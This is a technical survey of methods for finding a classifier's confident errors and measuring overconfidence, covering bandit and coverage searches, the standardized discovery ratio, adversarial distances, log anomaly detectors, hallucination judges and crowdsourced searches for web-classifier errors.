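The second stage treats the choice of which group to sample next as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player with a fixed number of turns must divide them between trying new slot machines with unknown payouts and returning to the one that has paid best so far. The algorithm first asks the oracle about one prediction from each group. After that, it always picks the group with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for groups it has sampled less. A confident error earns a reward of 1, minus a small charge for the label. Each query removes a prediction from its group,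 which changes the share of errors left, so the algorithm gives older results less weight as a group shrinks.

The search can work only if errors cluster and the available features can distinguish groups with many errors from groups with few. For example, if colour were the only feature, no search could separate white dogs from white cats.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 Amazon reviews, 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and two sets of 10,000 sentences about films. They measured clustering by entropy, which is low when a few groups contain most of the errors. The entropy was 32 to 37 per cent lower than in random groups of the same sizes, so the errors did cluster. However, this was partly because the researchers had created the bias themselves on three of the four tasks, by removing whole subgroups from the training data. Errors from blind spots that arise by accident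 may cluster less.

They judged the bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward it lost compared with always sampling the best group. It had the lowest regret on three tasks and came a close second to a standard alternative on the Amazon reviews. On the photographs, the full method beat both random sampling and labelling the least confident predictions. It also beat two methods that looked for inputs unlike the training data, although those had access to the training set.

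The groups of photographs included white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. The algorithm sampled all the chihuahuas, repeatedly sampled the brown dogs, and mostly avoided the white cats, which were represented in the classifier's training data. A designer could use descriptions like these to stop the model from answering on inputs that fit an error-prone group, or retrain it on the errors.

### Many errors or many kinds of error

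The bandit algorithm earns the same reward for finding the tenth misclassified white chihuahua as for finding the first error of a new kind. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argue that this gives a user a poor picture of what the classifier gets wrong. When they searched the photographs for cats labelled as dogs, the best bandit policy returned very similar images, mostly of mackerel tabbies near a cage, which would show a user only one blind spot. The reward also ignores how much of a blind spot the errors cover and whether the inputs are common or rare.

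Bansal and Weld instead reward a search for how well the errors it finds cover the test set:

$$U(Q) = \sum_{x} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S}\, \text{sim}(x, q)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of queried points, $S$ is the set of errors among them, and $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence on test input $x$. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero with distance. Each input's contribution depends on its similarity to the closest known error, so a second misclassified tabby close to the first adds almost nothing, while an error in a crowded region with no known errors adds a lot.

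Finding the best set of queries is intractable, so Bansal and Weld use a greedy search that picks the point with the highest expected gain at each step. The search first estimates where the errors are from the classifier's confidence, then updates the estimate for each cluster as labels come in. For comparison, they ran a greedy search that was given the location of every error, which provides an upper bound they could compute.

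| Task | Gain in coverage over the bandit search | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

Bansal and Weld expected the bandit search to do worse here because its designers had not aimed for coverage. The gains show that the two objectives lead to different errors. Neither objective accounts for whether those errors point to a fault in the model's confidence.

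### Expected and excess errors

Both searches reward any error above the threshold. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that even a perfectly calibrated model must make such errors. Finding 35 errors among 100 predictions made with a confidence of exactly 0.65 only confirms that the confidence is accurate. A user who knows the error rate can plan for it, for instance by checking those predictions, but will take too few precautions if the confidence is too high. Maurer and Bennette therefore look only for errors in excess of the number implied by the model's confidence.

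They also found a weakness in the coverage measure. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 test points from each of Bansal and Weld's four datasets and allowed 100 queries per sample. On all four, labelling the least confident predictions among those with confidence above 0.65 produced more coverage than the search Bansal and Weld had designed for the measure. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite ranking on the same datasets, so the result seems to depend on details of the experiment.

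Maurer and Bennette's explanation follows from the formula, regardless of which search scores higher. The formula uses the confidence of the points near an error rather than that of the error itself. A search can therefore score well by collecting low-confidence errors, which are easy to find, as long as there are confident predictions nearby.

### The standardized discovery ratio

To measure excess errors, Maurer and Bennette adapted a ratio from medical statistics. The standardized mortality ratio divides the number of deaths in a group of patients by the number expected from their initial risk. The standardized discovery ratio, or SDR, does the same for errors:

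$$\text{SDR} = \frac{|S|}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - c_q)}$$

The numerator is the number of errors among the queried points. The denominator is the expected number of errors, found by adding up the chance of error that the model's confidence implies for each point. A ratio of 1 means the search found as many errors as expected, and a ratio of 2 means it found twice as many.

In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, the 600 at 0.95 included 60 errors where 30 were expected, a ratio of 2. The 400 at 0.70 included the expected 120, a ratio of 1. The overall ratio is 180/150, or 1.2. Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), the SDR distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, which gives a ratio below 1. The two can therefore cancel when predictions are pooled.

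The SDR also responds more strongly to overconfidence near the top of the scale. In each row below, accuracy is 0.05 lower than confidence, so rows with the same number of predictions would add the same amount to the ECE.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | SDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 1.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 6 |

At 0.99 confidence, the model is wrong six times as often as it should be, which matters a great deal to someone who accepts those predictions unchecked. But this ratio of actual to expected errors (the SDR) becomes unstable when very few errors are expected. A calibrated model makes an average of 0.05 errors in 50 predictions at 0.999, so a single error gives an SDR of 20, even though a calibrated model has about a 5 per cent chance of making at least one.

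The search that Maurer and Bennette propose gives each error made at confidence $c$ a reward of $\ln(1/(1-c))$, rather than maximizing the SDR directly. The reward is 1.05 for an error at 0.65 and 3.00 for one at 0.95. It is the logarithm of the number of queries needed on average to find an error by picking at random among a calibrated model's predictions at that confidence, which is about 20 at 0.95. To encourage variety, the search then subtracts the average distance from the test points to their nearest known error. This term comes from the facility location problem, in which a company wants to place its sites close to its customers. After each label, a logistic regression uses the features and the confidence to estimate which of the remaining predictions are likely to be wrong.

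### What the four classifiers got wrong

Maurer and Bennette compared their search with the bandit search, the coverage search and a method that labels the least confident predictions, again with 100 queries on each of 1,000 samples. For the two film tasks, the training data lacked a subgroup that a decision tree had picked out. The Amazon classifier was trained on electronics reviews and then applied to book reviews. The text classifiers were logistic regressions on single words, and the image classifier was a convolutional network. In each case Maurer and Bennette identified the range of confidence where overconfidence was strongest.

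| Task | Missing from the training data | Strongest overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | A subgroup of objective sentences | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | A subgroup of negative sentences | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | All book reviews | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Cats and dogs | Black cats | 0.75 to 0.95 |

On the two film tasks, all four searches had similar SDRs. The excess errors had confidence just above the threshold, so even the search that started with the least confident predictions found them. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, the excess errors had higher confidence, and Maurer and Bennett's search typically had the highest SDR. On the photographs, its median SDR was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the other two.

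A rule that sends every prediction below 0.80 to a person for review would cover the range where the film classifiers were most overconfident, but miss the range where the Amazon classifier was most overconfident.

### How many errors are enough

The SDR does not measure the strength of the evidence, because a ratio of 2 can come from two errors or from two hundred. If a calibrated model makes $n$ predictions with confidence $c$ and its errors are independent, the number of errors has mean $n(1-c)$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n\,c\,(1-c)}$. For 600 predictions at 0.95, the mean is 30 and the standard deviation is about 5.3. The 60 errors in the example are more than five standard deviations above the mean, and a calibrated model would make that many in fewer than one in a million such sets.

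Small samples give much weaker evidence, as the table shows for predictions at 0.95.

| Predictions | Expected errors | Errors found | SDR | Chance of at least that many if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 600 | 30 | 60 | 2 | under 0.000001 |

Three errors in 20 give a higher ratio than 60 in 600, but a calibrated model would make three or more errors in 20 about one time in thirteen. The calculation also assumes the errors are independent. Ten photographs of the same white dog are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so near-duplicates make a result look stronger than it is.

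A single confident error is usually weak evidence of miscalibration. The sentiment classifier called a "dejected" message positive with confidence 0.94, and a calibrated model makes six errors in every hundred predictions at that level. One error can refute calibration only when the stated confidence is exactly 1, because a calibrated model is never wrong at that level. Softmax outputs don't quite reach 1, but a program may round 0.996 to 1.00, so this test requires the unrounded figure.

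When a model makes an error at a confidence just below 1, the strength of the evidence against its calibration depends on how someone found the error. Suppose a tester picks one input in advance and the model labels it incorrectly with confidence 0.999. A calibrated model would do that once in a thousand times, so the tester has good reason to doubt the confidence. But if the tester found the error by searching 5,000 predictions at 0.999, it gives little reason for doubt, because a calibrated model would make about five errors among them. Someone who reports an error at 0.999 should therefore also report how many predictions at that confidence they examined.

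### When a search chooses the points

These calculations apply to a random sample of a model's predictions, but a search deliberately selects points non-randomly. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, prove that if the expected SDR of a random sample is above 1, then the model's accuracy is lower than its confidence at some confidence level. They warn that a high SDR from a search does not prove this, because the points are not an independent random sample.

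Suppose a model labels 1,000 animals "cat" with confidence 0.95, and 50 of them are dogs. Of the 1,000 animals, 100 are white, and 40 of those are dogs.

| Animals labelled "cat" | Predictions | Expected errors | Errors | SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100 | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| Other colours | 900 | 45 | 10 | 0.22 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on these predictions overall, so a random sample of 50 would contain 2.5 errors on average, as its confidence of 0.95 implies. A search that took all 50 from the white animals would find about 20 errors and an SDR of about 8. That result shows that 0.95 is far too high for white animals, even though the model is calibrated overall. Anyone using the model on white animals needs to know this, but an overall ratio of 1 doesn't show it.

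A fair test has to define its group without using the true label, so the group here has to be "white animals" and not "white dogs". Because every dog that the model labels "cat" is an error, white dogs labelled "cat" with 0.95 confidence would have an SDR of 20 even if the model were calibrated for animals of every colour.

Bennette and colleagues trained a convolutional network on photographs of dogs and cats that included no black cats, then applied temperature scaling using validation images. On the test set, the network's reliability diagram for "cat" predictions showed very little overconfidence.

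The search uses a measure called adversarial distance. For each image, it finds a small change to the pixels that makes the network switch labels, then compares the size of that change with what is usual for images at the same confidence. If an unusually small change is enough, the network's confidence may be too high. The search ranks the images without needing their true labels and sends the most suspicious ones to the oracle first.

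After 20 queries, the adversarial search had found on average four times as many errors as the confidences predicted, and after 50 queries still more than twice as many. Random sampling, the bandit search and the coverage search each found about as many errors as predicted. Labelling the least confident predictions found more errors in total, but only at the expected rate. The adversarial search and random sampling chose images of similar confidence, so confidence cannot explain the difference in their errors.

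The first errors the search found were mostly images of dogs with light fur or on a light background. The training data had no black cats, so the network had learned to treat light colours as a sign of a cat, and a tool that highlights the influential parts of an image picked out light patches. The network's reliability diagram barely showed this blind spot. The averages come from 1,000 runs, but all of them used one trained network and samples from one test set. They show that the search reliably finds this blind spot, but they don't measure how often other networks have one.

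Unlike the adversarial search, the bandit search and Maurer and Bennette's search use the labels they have already received to choose the next point. This does not by itself inflate the number of errors. If the confidence were right for every kind of input, each prediction at 0.95 would have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong whatever the animal looked like. Earlier labels would then not help to locate the next error, and no search with a fixed number of queries could find more errors than expected on average. A search that consistently finds more is therefore evidence that the confidence is too high on some kind of input, even if the model is calibrated overall.

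A single search can still mislead if someone stops as soon as the ratio looks high or reports only the worst group. If someone labels 20 predictions made with 0.95 confidence in each of 20 groups, the chance that at least one group contains three or more errors is about 79 per cent, even when the confidence is right in every group. A suspicious group can be checked by drawing a new sample from it, with the size fixed in advance, and counting the errors again.

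One-sided training data do not always lead to excess errors. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, adapted the adversarial search to numerical data and tested it on three deliberately biased classifiers. One of these, trained on too few objective sentences, classified sentences as subjective or objective. Its accuracy fell from 98 per cent in training to 81 per cent on the test set, which the researchers attribute mainly to the bias. Yet on its "subjective" predictions, the adversarial search had an SDR very close to 1, and the other searches had SDRs below 1. The classifier made many more errors than in training, but its confidence in those predictions was low enough to account for them.

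The other two classifiers made more errors than expected. One distinguished nasal from oral speech sounds, and its training data included only oral sounds with positive values on one measurement. The adversarial search found about twice the expected number of errors for this classifier. The other classified yeast proteins after training on 150 examples chosen for their extreme values. It was overconfident in its high-confidence predictions, where few errors are expected. Every search had a ratio of observed to expected errors above 1, and the adversarial search's ratio was much higher.

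All these experiments used stored labels in place of a human oracle, which is reasonable for cats and dogs. For tasks without a clear right answer, there may be no oracle. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) studies models that judge other models' work, and points out that detecting a judge's blind spot requires correct answers from an independent source. It therefore uses mathematics problems as a stand-in for such tasks, hiding the known solutions from the judge and using them only to count its mistakes.

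## Log anomaly detectors with moderate calibration error and very confident mistakes

Searching for excess errors requires someone to label the predictions the search picks out. Developers who already have a labelled test set can do something simpler and average the model's confidence over its wrong predictions alone. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, did this for models that monitor the logs of large computers. The averages were often above 0.9, even when calibration looked moderate or excellent by the usual measures.

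### Detectors that read computer logs

A log is the running record of messages that a computer system writes about its own operation. A log anomaly detector labels short sequences of these messages as normal or anomalous. A false alarm wastes an operator's time, but at least someone looks at the case. If the detector confidently labels an anomaly as normal, nobody has a reason to check it.

Li and colleagues tested five detectors. TextCNN and LightLog are convolutional networks, and LogRobust is a recurrent network, which processes messages in order. NeuralLog and GPT-2 build on pretrained language models. The logs came from four supercomputer datasets (BGL, Spirit, Liberty and Thunderbird), each with 4.7 to 10 million messages. Anomalies made up 0.49 to 32 per cent of the data. The researchers trained the detectors on the earliest 70 per cent of each log and tested them on the latest 20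 per cent.

They call their measure confidence on errors, or CoE. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of wrong predictions and $c_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, then

$$\text{CoE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}} c_i$$

With two classes, confidence is always at least 0.5, so the CoE is too. Before recalibration, the CoE was above 0.9 in 15 of the 20 combinations of detector and dataset.

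Changing the detectors did little to lower the CoE. One experiment varied the size of a simple neural network. Accuracy was above 99.9 per cent at every size, and the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score stayed very small, but the CoE rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as the network grew. Another experiment fine-tuned a detector with more and more trainable weights. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies caught, rose from 0.61 to 0.94, while the CoE stayed close to 1. The most effective change to training was giving errors on the rarer class more weight in the loss, which lowered the CoE on anomalous logs from 0.996 to 0.718.

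The researchers also varied how many messages the detector processed at once, from 5 to 30. Accuracy stayed above 98 per cent, the ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.17, and the CoE fell from 0.98 to 0.90. These numbers are difficult to reconcile. Overconfidence in a bin cannot exceed the bin's error rate, so with an overall error rate below 2 per cent, overconfidence can account for at most 0.02 of the ECE. The remaining 0.11 or more would have to come from underconfidence, and average confidence over all predictions could be at most 0.89. The detector would then be more confident when wrong than when right, although Li and colleagues describe confidence as similar in the two cases. The ECE may therefore cover a different set of predictions from the accuracy, such as the anomalous logs alone.

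### Why a small blind spot barely moves the ECE

Li and colleagues explain the contrast between low calibration error and high CoE by the number of correct predictions, which dominate any average over the whole test set. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a blind spot contains a share $w$ of all inputs, with a gap $g$ between confidence and accuracy, and the other predictions in its bin are calibrated. If the bin holds a share $W$ of all inputs, its overall gap is $(w/W)\,g$. The ECE multiplies that gap by $W$, so the blind spot adds

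$$W \times \frac{w}{W}\, g = w\,g$$

A bin's contribution to the calibration error doesn't depend on the bin's size, only on how far its number of errors is from the number its confidence implies, divided by the size of the test set. If 100 of 10,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.20, they contain 80 errors instead of the implied five and add 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 to the calibration error. Chance alone produces a gap of about 0.0075 between confidence and accuracy in a bin of 1,000 calibrated predictions at 0.9.

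Even this small increase disappears if the rest of the bin is slightly underconfident. Suppose the bin holds half of all inputs, and the predictions outside the blind spot have a confidence of 0.95 but are right 96.5 per cent of the time. Their underconfidence then almost exactly cancels the overconfidence inside the blind spot.

Rare anomalies make the problem worse. On data with 0.49 per cent anomalies, a program that labelled everything normal with a confidence of 1 would miss every anomaly and still have an ECE of only 0.0049. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific question answering, states more generally that the ECE mostly reflects overall accuracy when confidences bunch together in a narrow range or at the extremes.

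*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trained model that predicts early in an AI agent's run whether the run will succeed or fail. After the researchers corrected for how common each outcome was, the pooled gap between confidence and outcome was 0.017 for success and 0.042 for failure. But when they separated the results by target and type of prediction, three groups had gaps of 0.142, 0.111 and 0.105.

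### Confidence on errors in a calibrated model

The CoE avoids this dilution because it leaves out the correct predictions. To interpret it, one needs to know what value a calibrated model would have. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, provide a way to work this out. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy, $o$ its mean confidence on errors, and $u$ its mean doubt on correct predictions, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The mean confidence over all predictions is a weighted average of the two groups, and in a calibrated model it equals the accuracy:

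$$(1-A)\,o + A\,(1-u) = A$$

$$(1-A)\,o = A\,u \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{o}{u} = \frac{A}{1-A}$$

The right-hand side is the odds of being correct, so if a calibrated model is right 99 per cent of the time, its average confidence on its errors must be 99 times its average doubt on its correct predictions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) had earlier proved a similar relation for two-class scores.

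The identity limits the ratio of $o$ to $u$, but not the size of $o$. The table shows two perfectly calibrated models that each make ten errors in 1,000 predictions.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 1,000 at 0.99 | 980 at 1, and 20 at 0.5 |
| Errors | 10 at 0.99 | 10 at 0.5 |
| Mean confidence on errors | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Mean doubt on correct predictions | 0.01 | 0.00505 |
| Ratio | 99 | 99 |
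| ECE | 0 | 0 |

Model C has a confidence of 0.99 on every prediction, including its errors, so its high CoE is not a sign of miscalibration. It lacks discrimination, because its confidence can't be used to tell which ten predictions are wrong. Model D's ten errors are all among 20 low-confidence predictions, which a person could check.

Sometimes no model could do better than Model C. Wenger and colleagues give an example in which the most probable class is correct 75 per cent of the time, and nothing in the input indicates when it will be wrong. A model that outputs the true probabilities has a mean confidence of 0.75 on its errors. It could lower its confidence on errors only by becoming underconfident on its correct predictions. Wenger and colleagues call mean confidence on errors "overconfidence", but in this example the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

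Calibration does set an upper limit on the CoE. Among a calibrated model's predictions with confidence $c$, a share $1-c$ is wrong, so

$$o = \frac{E[c(1-c)]}{E[1-c]} = \frac{A - E[c^2]}{1-A} \le \frac{A - A^2}{1-A} = A$$

The inequality holds because the average of $c^2$ is at least the square of the average of $c$. The CoE of a calibrated model therefore cannot exceed its accuracy, and equals it only when every prediction has the same confidence. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) derives the same limit from its own measure.

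### What the log results show

A CoE above the model's accuracy is evidence of overconfidence, provided there are enough errors to average. Most of the striking results from the log detectors do not meet that test. The simple networks had a CoE between 0.90 and 0.99, but their accuracy was above 0.999. In the experiment on message length, the CoE was at most 0.98, and the accuracy was above 0.98. A calibrated detector could produce either set of figures, although Li and colleagues interpret a high CoE as systematic overconfidence.

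GPT-2's CoE of 1.000 on both Liberty and Thunderbird is stronger evidence. Allowing for rounding, a calibrated detector could have a CoE that high only if at least 99.95 per cent of its predictions were correct.

Li and colleagues also report that calibration error was much higher on anomalous logs than on normal ones, more than ten times higher for three of the detectors. This comparison groups the logs by their true class, which makes even a calibrated detector look poorly calibrated on the rare class, as with the white dogs labelled "cat". Grouping the logs by predicted label would be fairer.

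Here too, near-duplicates can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The detectors usually read ten messages at a time and move forward by one, so neighbouring sequences share nine messages. A single missed event can therefore appear as several confident errors.

A high CoE still matters to operators, whatever its cause. If confidence on errors is about as high as confidence on correct predictions, a rule that sends low-confidence predictions to a person will catch few of the errors. Better calibration alone may not change this, as Model C illustrates. A high CoE also does not show whether the model has a blind spot, because the average is the same whether the errors are scattered or all come from one kind of event.

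### Recalibrating from inside the detector

Li and colleagues propose Log Reconstruction and Distance (LoRD) to lower confidence on errors. Temperature scaling uses only the logits, but LoRD also uses the detector's hidden representation, the list of numbers the network computes from the input on its way to a prediction. So LoRD can give different confidences to two inputs with the same logits.

1. Run the trained detector on validation data and separate the sequences it labels normal from those it labels anomalous.
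2. For each predicted label, train an autoencoder on the hidden representations of the correct predictions. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it.
3. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the original. A large distance means that the input is unlike those the detector classified correctly.
4. Use the validation errors to choose two distance thresholds for each label.
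5. On new data, raise confidence where the distance is small, lower it towards 0.5 where the distance is large, and leave it alone in between. The predicted label never changes.

LoRD had the lowest CoE, between 0.500 and 0.702, in all 20 combinations of detector and dataset. Selected results show how differently temperature scaling performed.

| Dataset | Detector | CoE before | Temperature scaling | LoRD |
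|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | NeuralLog | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.509 |
| BGL | GPT-2 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.566 |
| Spirit | TextCNN | 0.890 | 0.862 | 0.556 |
| Liberty | NeuralLog | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.683 |
| Thunderbird | LightLog | 0.656 | 0.973 | 0.500 |

On Thunderbird, temperature scaling raised the CoE of four of the five detectors. This may be because the validation set had too few errors to hold confidence down, a problem that Mattei and Loureiro identified. For LightLog and NeuralLog, the results of temperature scaling and two other methods are identical on BGL and Spirit to three decimal places, including the standard deviations. This suggests a copying error, so these figures need checking.

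A low CoE is easy to achieve on its own, since setting every confidence to 0.5 gives the lowest possible value. It matters more that LoRD kept confidence high on the anomalies the detector caught. With LogRobust on BGL, mean confidence was 0.990 on detected anomalies and 0.541 on missed ones. When a single shared autoencoder replaced the two separate ones, confidence on missed anomalies was similar, at 0.582, but confidence on detected anomalies fell to 0.562, which removed almost all the difference between the two groups.

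LoRD helped less with false alarms, whose mean confidence was still 0.90 with LogRobust on Spirit. The method also depends on missed anomalies looking unusual inside the detector. If the detector labels a sequence normal and the sequence's distance is small, LoRD sets the confidence to exactly 1. This makes a missed anomaly that closely resembles normal logs even harder to find.

The lower confidences may not be calibrated either, because LoRD moves the most distant predictions towards 0.5 whether half of them are wrong or only a tenth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can worsen the ECE, the log loss or the Brier score, and that the thresholds may be unstable when there are few validation errors.

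### Comparing errors with the stated risk

A measure of confident errors is easier to interpret if it has a known value for a calibrated model. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose one called the calibrated size ratio, or CSR. It gives each error a weight of 1 divided by the stated chance of error, and divides the total by the number of predictions:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

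An error at 0.70 confidence counts as about 3.3, one at 0.95 as 20 and one at 0.999 as 1,000. A calibrated model has an expected CSR of 1. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, with 60 errors at 0.95 and 120 at 0.70, the CSR is (1,200 + 400)/1,000 = 1.6. A calibrated model would need about 1.6 times as many predictions to produce those errors. By the researchers' formula for chance variation, 1.6 is more than five standard deviations above 1.

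They also prove that a model can have a very small ECE and a CSR of any size. For example, suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with 0.99999 confidence and gets one wrong. Its ECE is just under 0.001, but its CSR is 100. By the formula, this CSR is almost ten standard deviations above 1, although a calibrated model would have about a 1 per cent chance of making at least one such error. Like the standardized discovery ratio, the CSR is unreliable when very few errors are expected.

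Recalibration can make the CSR worse, depending on the method. Martin-Maroto and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on 15 datasets. The CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets before recalibration, on ten after isotonic regression, and on none after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression assigns a probability of exactly 1 to its top step when all the held-out predictions in that step are correct, so any later error there is made with complete confidence.

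Like the ECE, the CSR does not use the type of input, so it can miss a blind spot that other predictions offset.

### Models that judge hallucinations

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of errors a model makes at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each, rather than writing text. The researchers gave five such models 9,852 items, mostly responses from language models, and asked whether each item contained a particular type of hallucination, such as a false fact, a claim its source did not support or a failure to follow instructions. They compared the results with those of gpt-6-sol, a general language model asked to state its own probabilities.

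| Judge | Share of decisions at 0.9 or above | Share of errors at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|
| clef | 25% | 10% |
| gpt-6-luna | 65% | 47% |
| gpt-6-sol | 88% | 69% |

The other three decision models made between 10 and 30 per cent of their errors at this level. These shares depend partly on how many decisions each model makes there. gpt-6-sol makes 88 per cent of its decisions at a confidence of 0.9 or above, so it would also make 88 per cent of its errors there if confidence were unrelated to correctness. The actual figure is 69 per cent, which is somewhat better than chance, but an operator who reviewed only the less confident verdicts would still miss more than two-thirds of the errors.

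Accuracy at the same confidence level tests calibration more directly. When gpt-6-luna's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 77 per cent of the time. A calibrated model would be right at least 90 per cent of the time, which means at least 13 fewer errors per 100 such verdicts. The expected calibration error of gpt-6-luna was 0.187, against 0.083 to 0.136 for the other decision models.

Overconfidence also varied with the type of hallucination, which a user knows before seeing any answers. On claims unsupported by their source, gpt-6-luna's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.31. Its accuracy was below 50 per cent at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95, and it wrongly flagged 70 per cent of the faithful responses. These items all came from one dataset, so the cause could be the dataset rather than the type of hallucination. Across the decision models, the dataset explained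 58 per cent of the variation in overconfidence and the model explained 15 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also tried passing the strongest model's least confident verdicts to other decision models. This improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hallucinated and clean items, by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on three types of hallucination. It gained only 0.7 points on failures to follow instructions and did not help on logical contradictions. Confidence was least reliable on these last two types.

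## Web-page classifiers that people were paid to fool

The measures described so far all need labelled data that include some of the model's errors. If the worst errors are very rare, a random test set may contain none of them. Attenberg and colleagues faced this problem in 2011 with two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off unsuitable web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They paid people to find pages that the classifiers got wrong. Many of the errors the workers found had a stated confidence of 100 per cent, but the results don't show how often the classifiers make such errors.

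### The cost of finding a rare error by sampling

The most serious error for a hate speech classifier is to label a hateful page benign, because an advertisement may then appear on it. Attenberg and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.1 per cent of web pages contain hate speech. Suppose the share is exactly 0.1 per cent and the classifier labels 95 per cent of each class correctly. On average, a random sample of 20,000 pages would then look like this:

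| | Labelled hate speech | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 19 | 1 |
| Benign | 999 | 18,981 |

The classifier would miss about 50,000 hateful pages in every billion, but reviewers would have to read an average of 20,000 pages to find one of them. Skipping the pages labelled hate speech would reduce that number by only about 1,000. A sample of 20,000 pages has only a 63 per cent chance of containing a missed page. Reviewers would need about 60,000 pages for a 95 per cent chance, and about 400,000 to collect 20 misses and see what those pages had in common.

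A reliability diagram drawn from a random sample has the same limit. A sample of 10,000 pages contains an average of 0.5 missed pages, and about six in ten such samples contain none. If the classifier labels benign pages with confidence close to 1, the top bin will then show almost perfect calibration. A larger sample would include some misses, but the correct predictions would dilute them, as with the rare log anomalies.

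Testers therefore usually stratify the sample by the classifier's score, dividing the scores into bins of equal width and drawing the same number of pages from each. This finds more errors because it samples more of the pages on which the classifier is uncertain. But with ten bins and 1,000 pages, only 100 pages come from the bin of pages that the classifier most confidently labels benign, which may hold most of the web. Those 100 are very unlikely to include a page that the classifier wrongly labeled benign.

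### How the task changed before it worked

Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers submitted the addresses of pages they expected a classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted human judges confirmed.

In the first version, workers waited a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so they could not tell which kinds of page worked. The researchers then had the system classify each page immediately and show the worker the result. A worker who disagreed with the label could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into money once the judges confirmed the error.

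Workers soon found that they could earn the bonus most easily by looking for harmless pages labelled as hate speech, which are far more common than missed hate speech. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that every label was wrong. In response, the researchers split the task in two, with one group of workers looking for offensive pages labelled benign and another looking for benign pages labelled offensive. The system could then immediately reject irrelevant submissions, such as a page submitted as missed hate speech that the classifier had clearly labelled as hate speech.

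The last change tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a page that the classifier mislabelled with close to 100 per cent confidence, and proportionally less if its confidence was 75 per cent. They also received a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence.

### What the workers found

The researchers compared the workers' submissions with random samples stratified by confidence.

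| Classifier | Errors in the stratified sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |

For hate speech, the judges had to check about eleven sampled pages to find one error, but fewer than four submitted pages. The search made better use of the judges' time, but it did not necessarily take less work overall. The sample's percentage counts every page that someone inspected, while the workers' percentage leaves out the pages they looked at and decided not to submit after seeing the classifier's label.

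The classifier's confidence in its errors differed more clearly between the two sets. About a quarter of the errors the workers found were offensive pages that it labelled benign with 100 per cent confidence, while most errors in the stratified samples were near the decision threshold.

If the system rounded confidence to the nearest whole per cent, even a calibrated classifier could be wrong about a few in every thousand pages it labelled with "100 per cent" confidence. On the web, that would leave many errors for workers to find. If the figure was exact, the errors prove that confidence exceeded accuracy, but not by how much.

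### Whether the errors formed groups

Attenberg and colleagues investigated whether the classifier's confident errors were unrelated oddities or fell into a few kinds of page that it consistently got wrong. They trained a new model on only the errors the workers had found, to distinguish the offensive pages labelled benign from the benign pages labelled offensive. They tested it by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

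The new model did well. A model trained the same way on pages from the stratified samples did less well, and each model did badly on the other's pages. The researchers concluded that the workers had found whole areas that the classifier missed, and that the two methods found different kinds of error.

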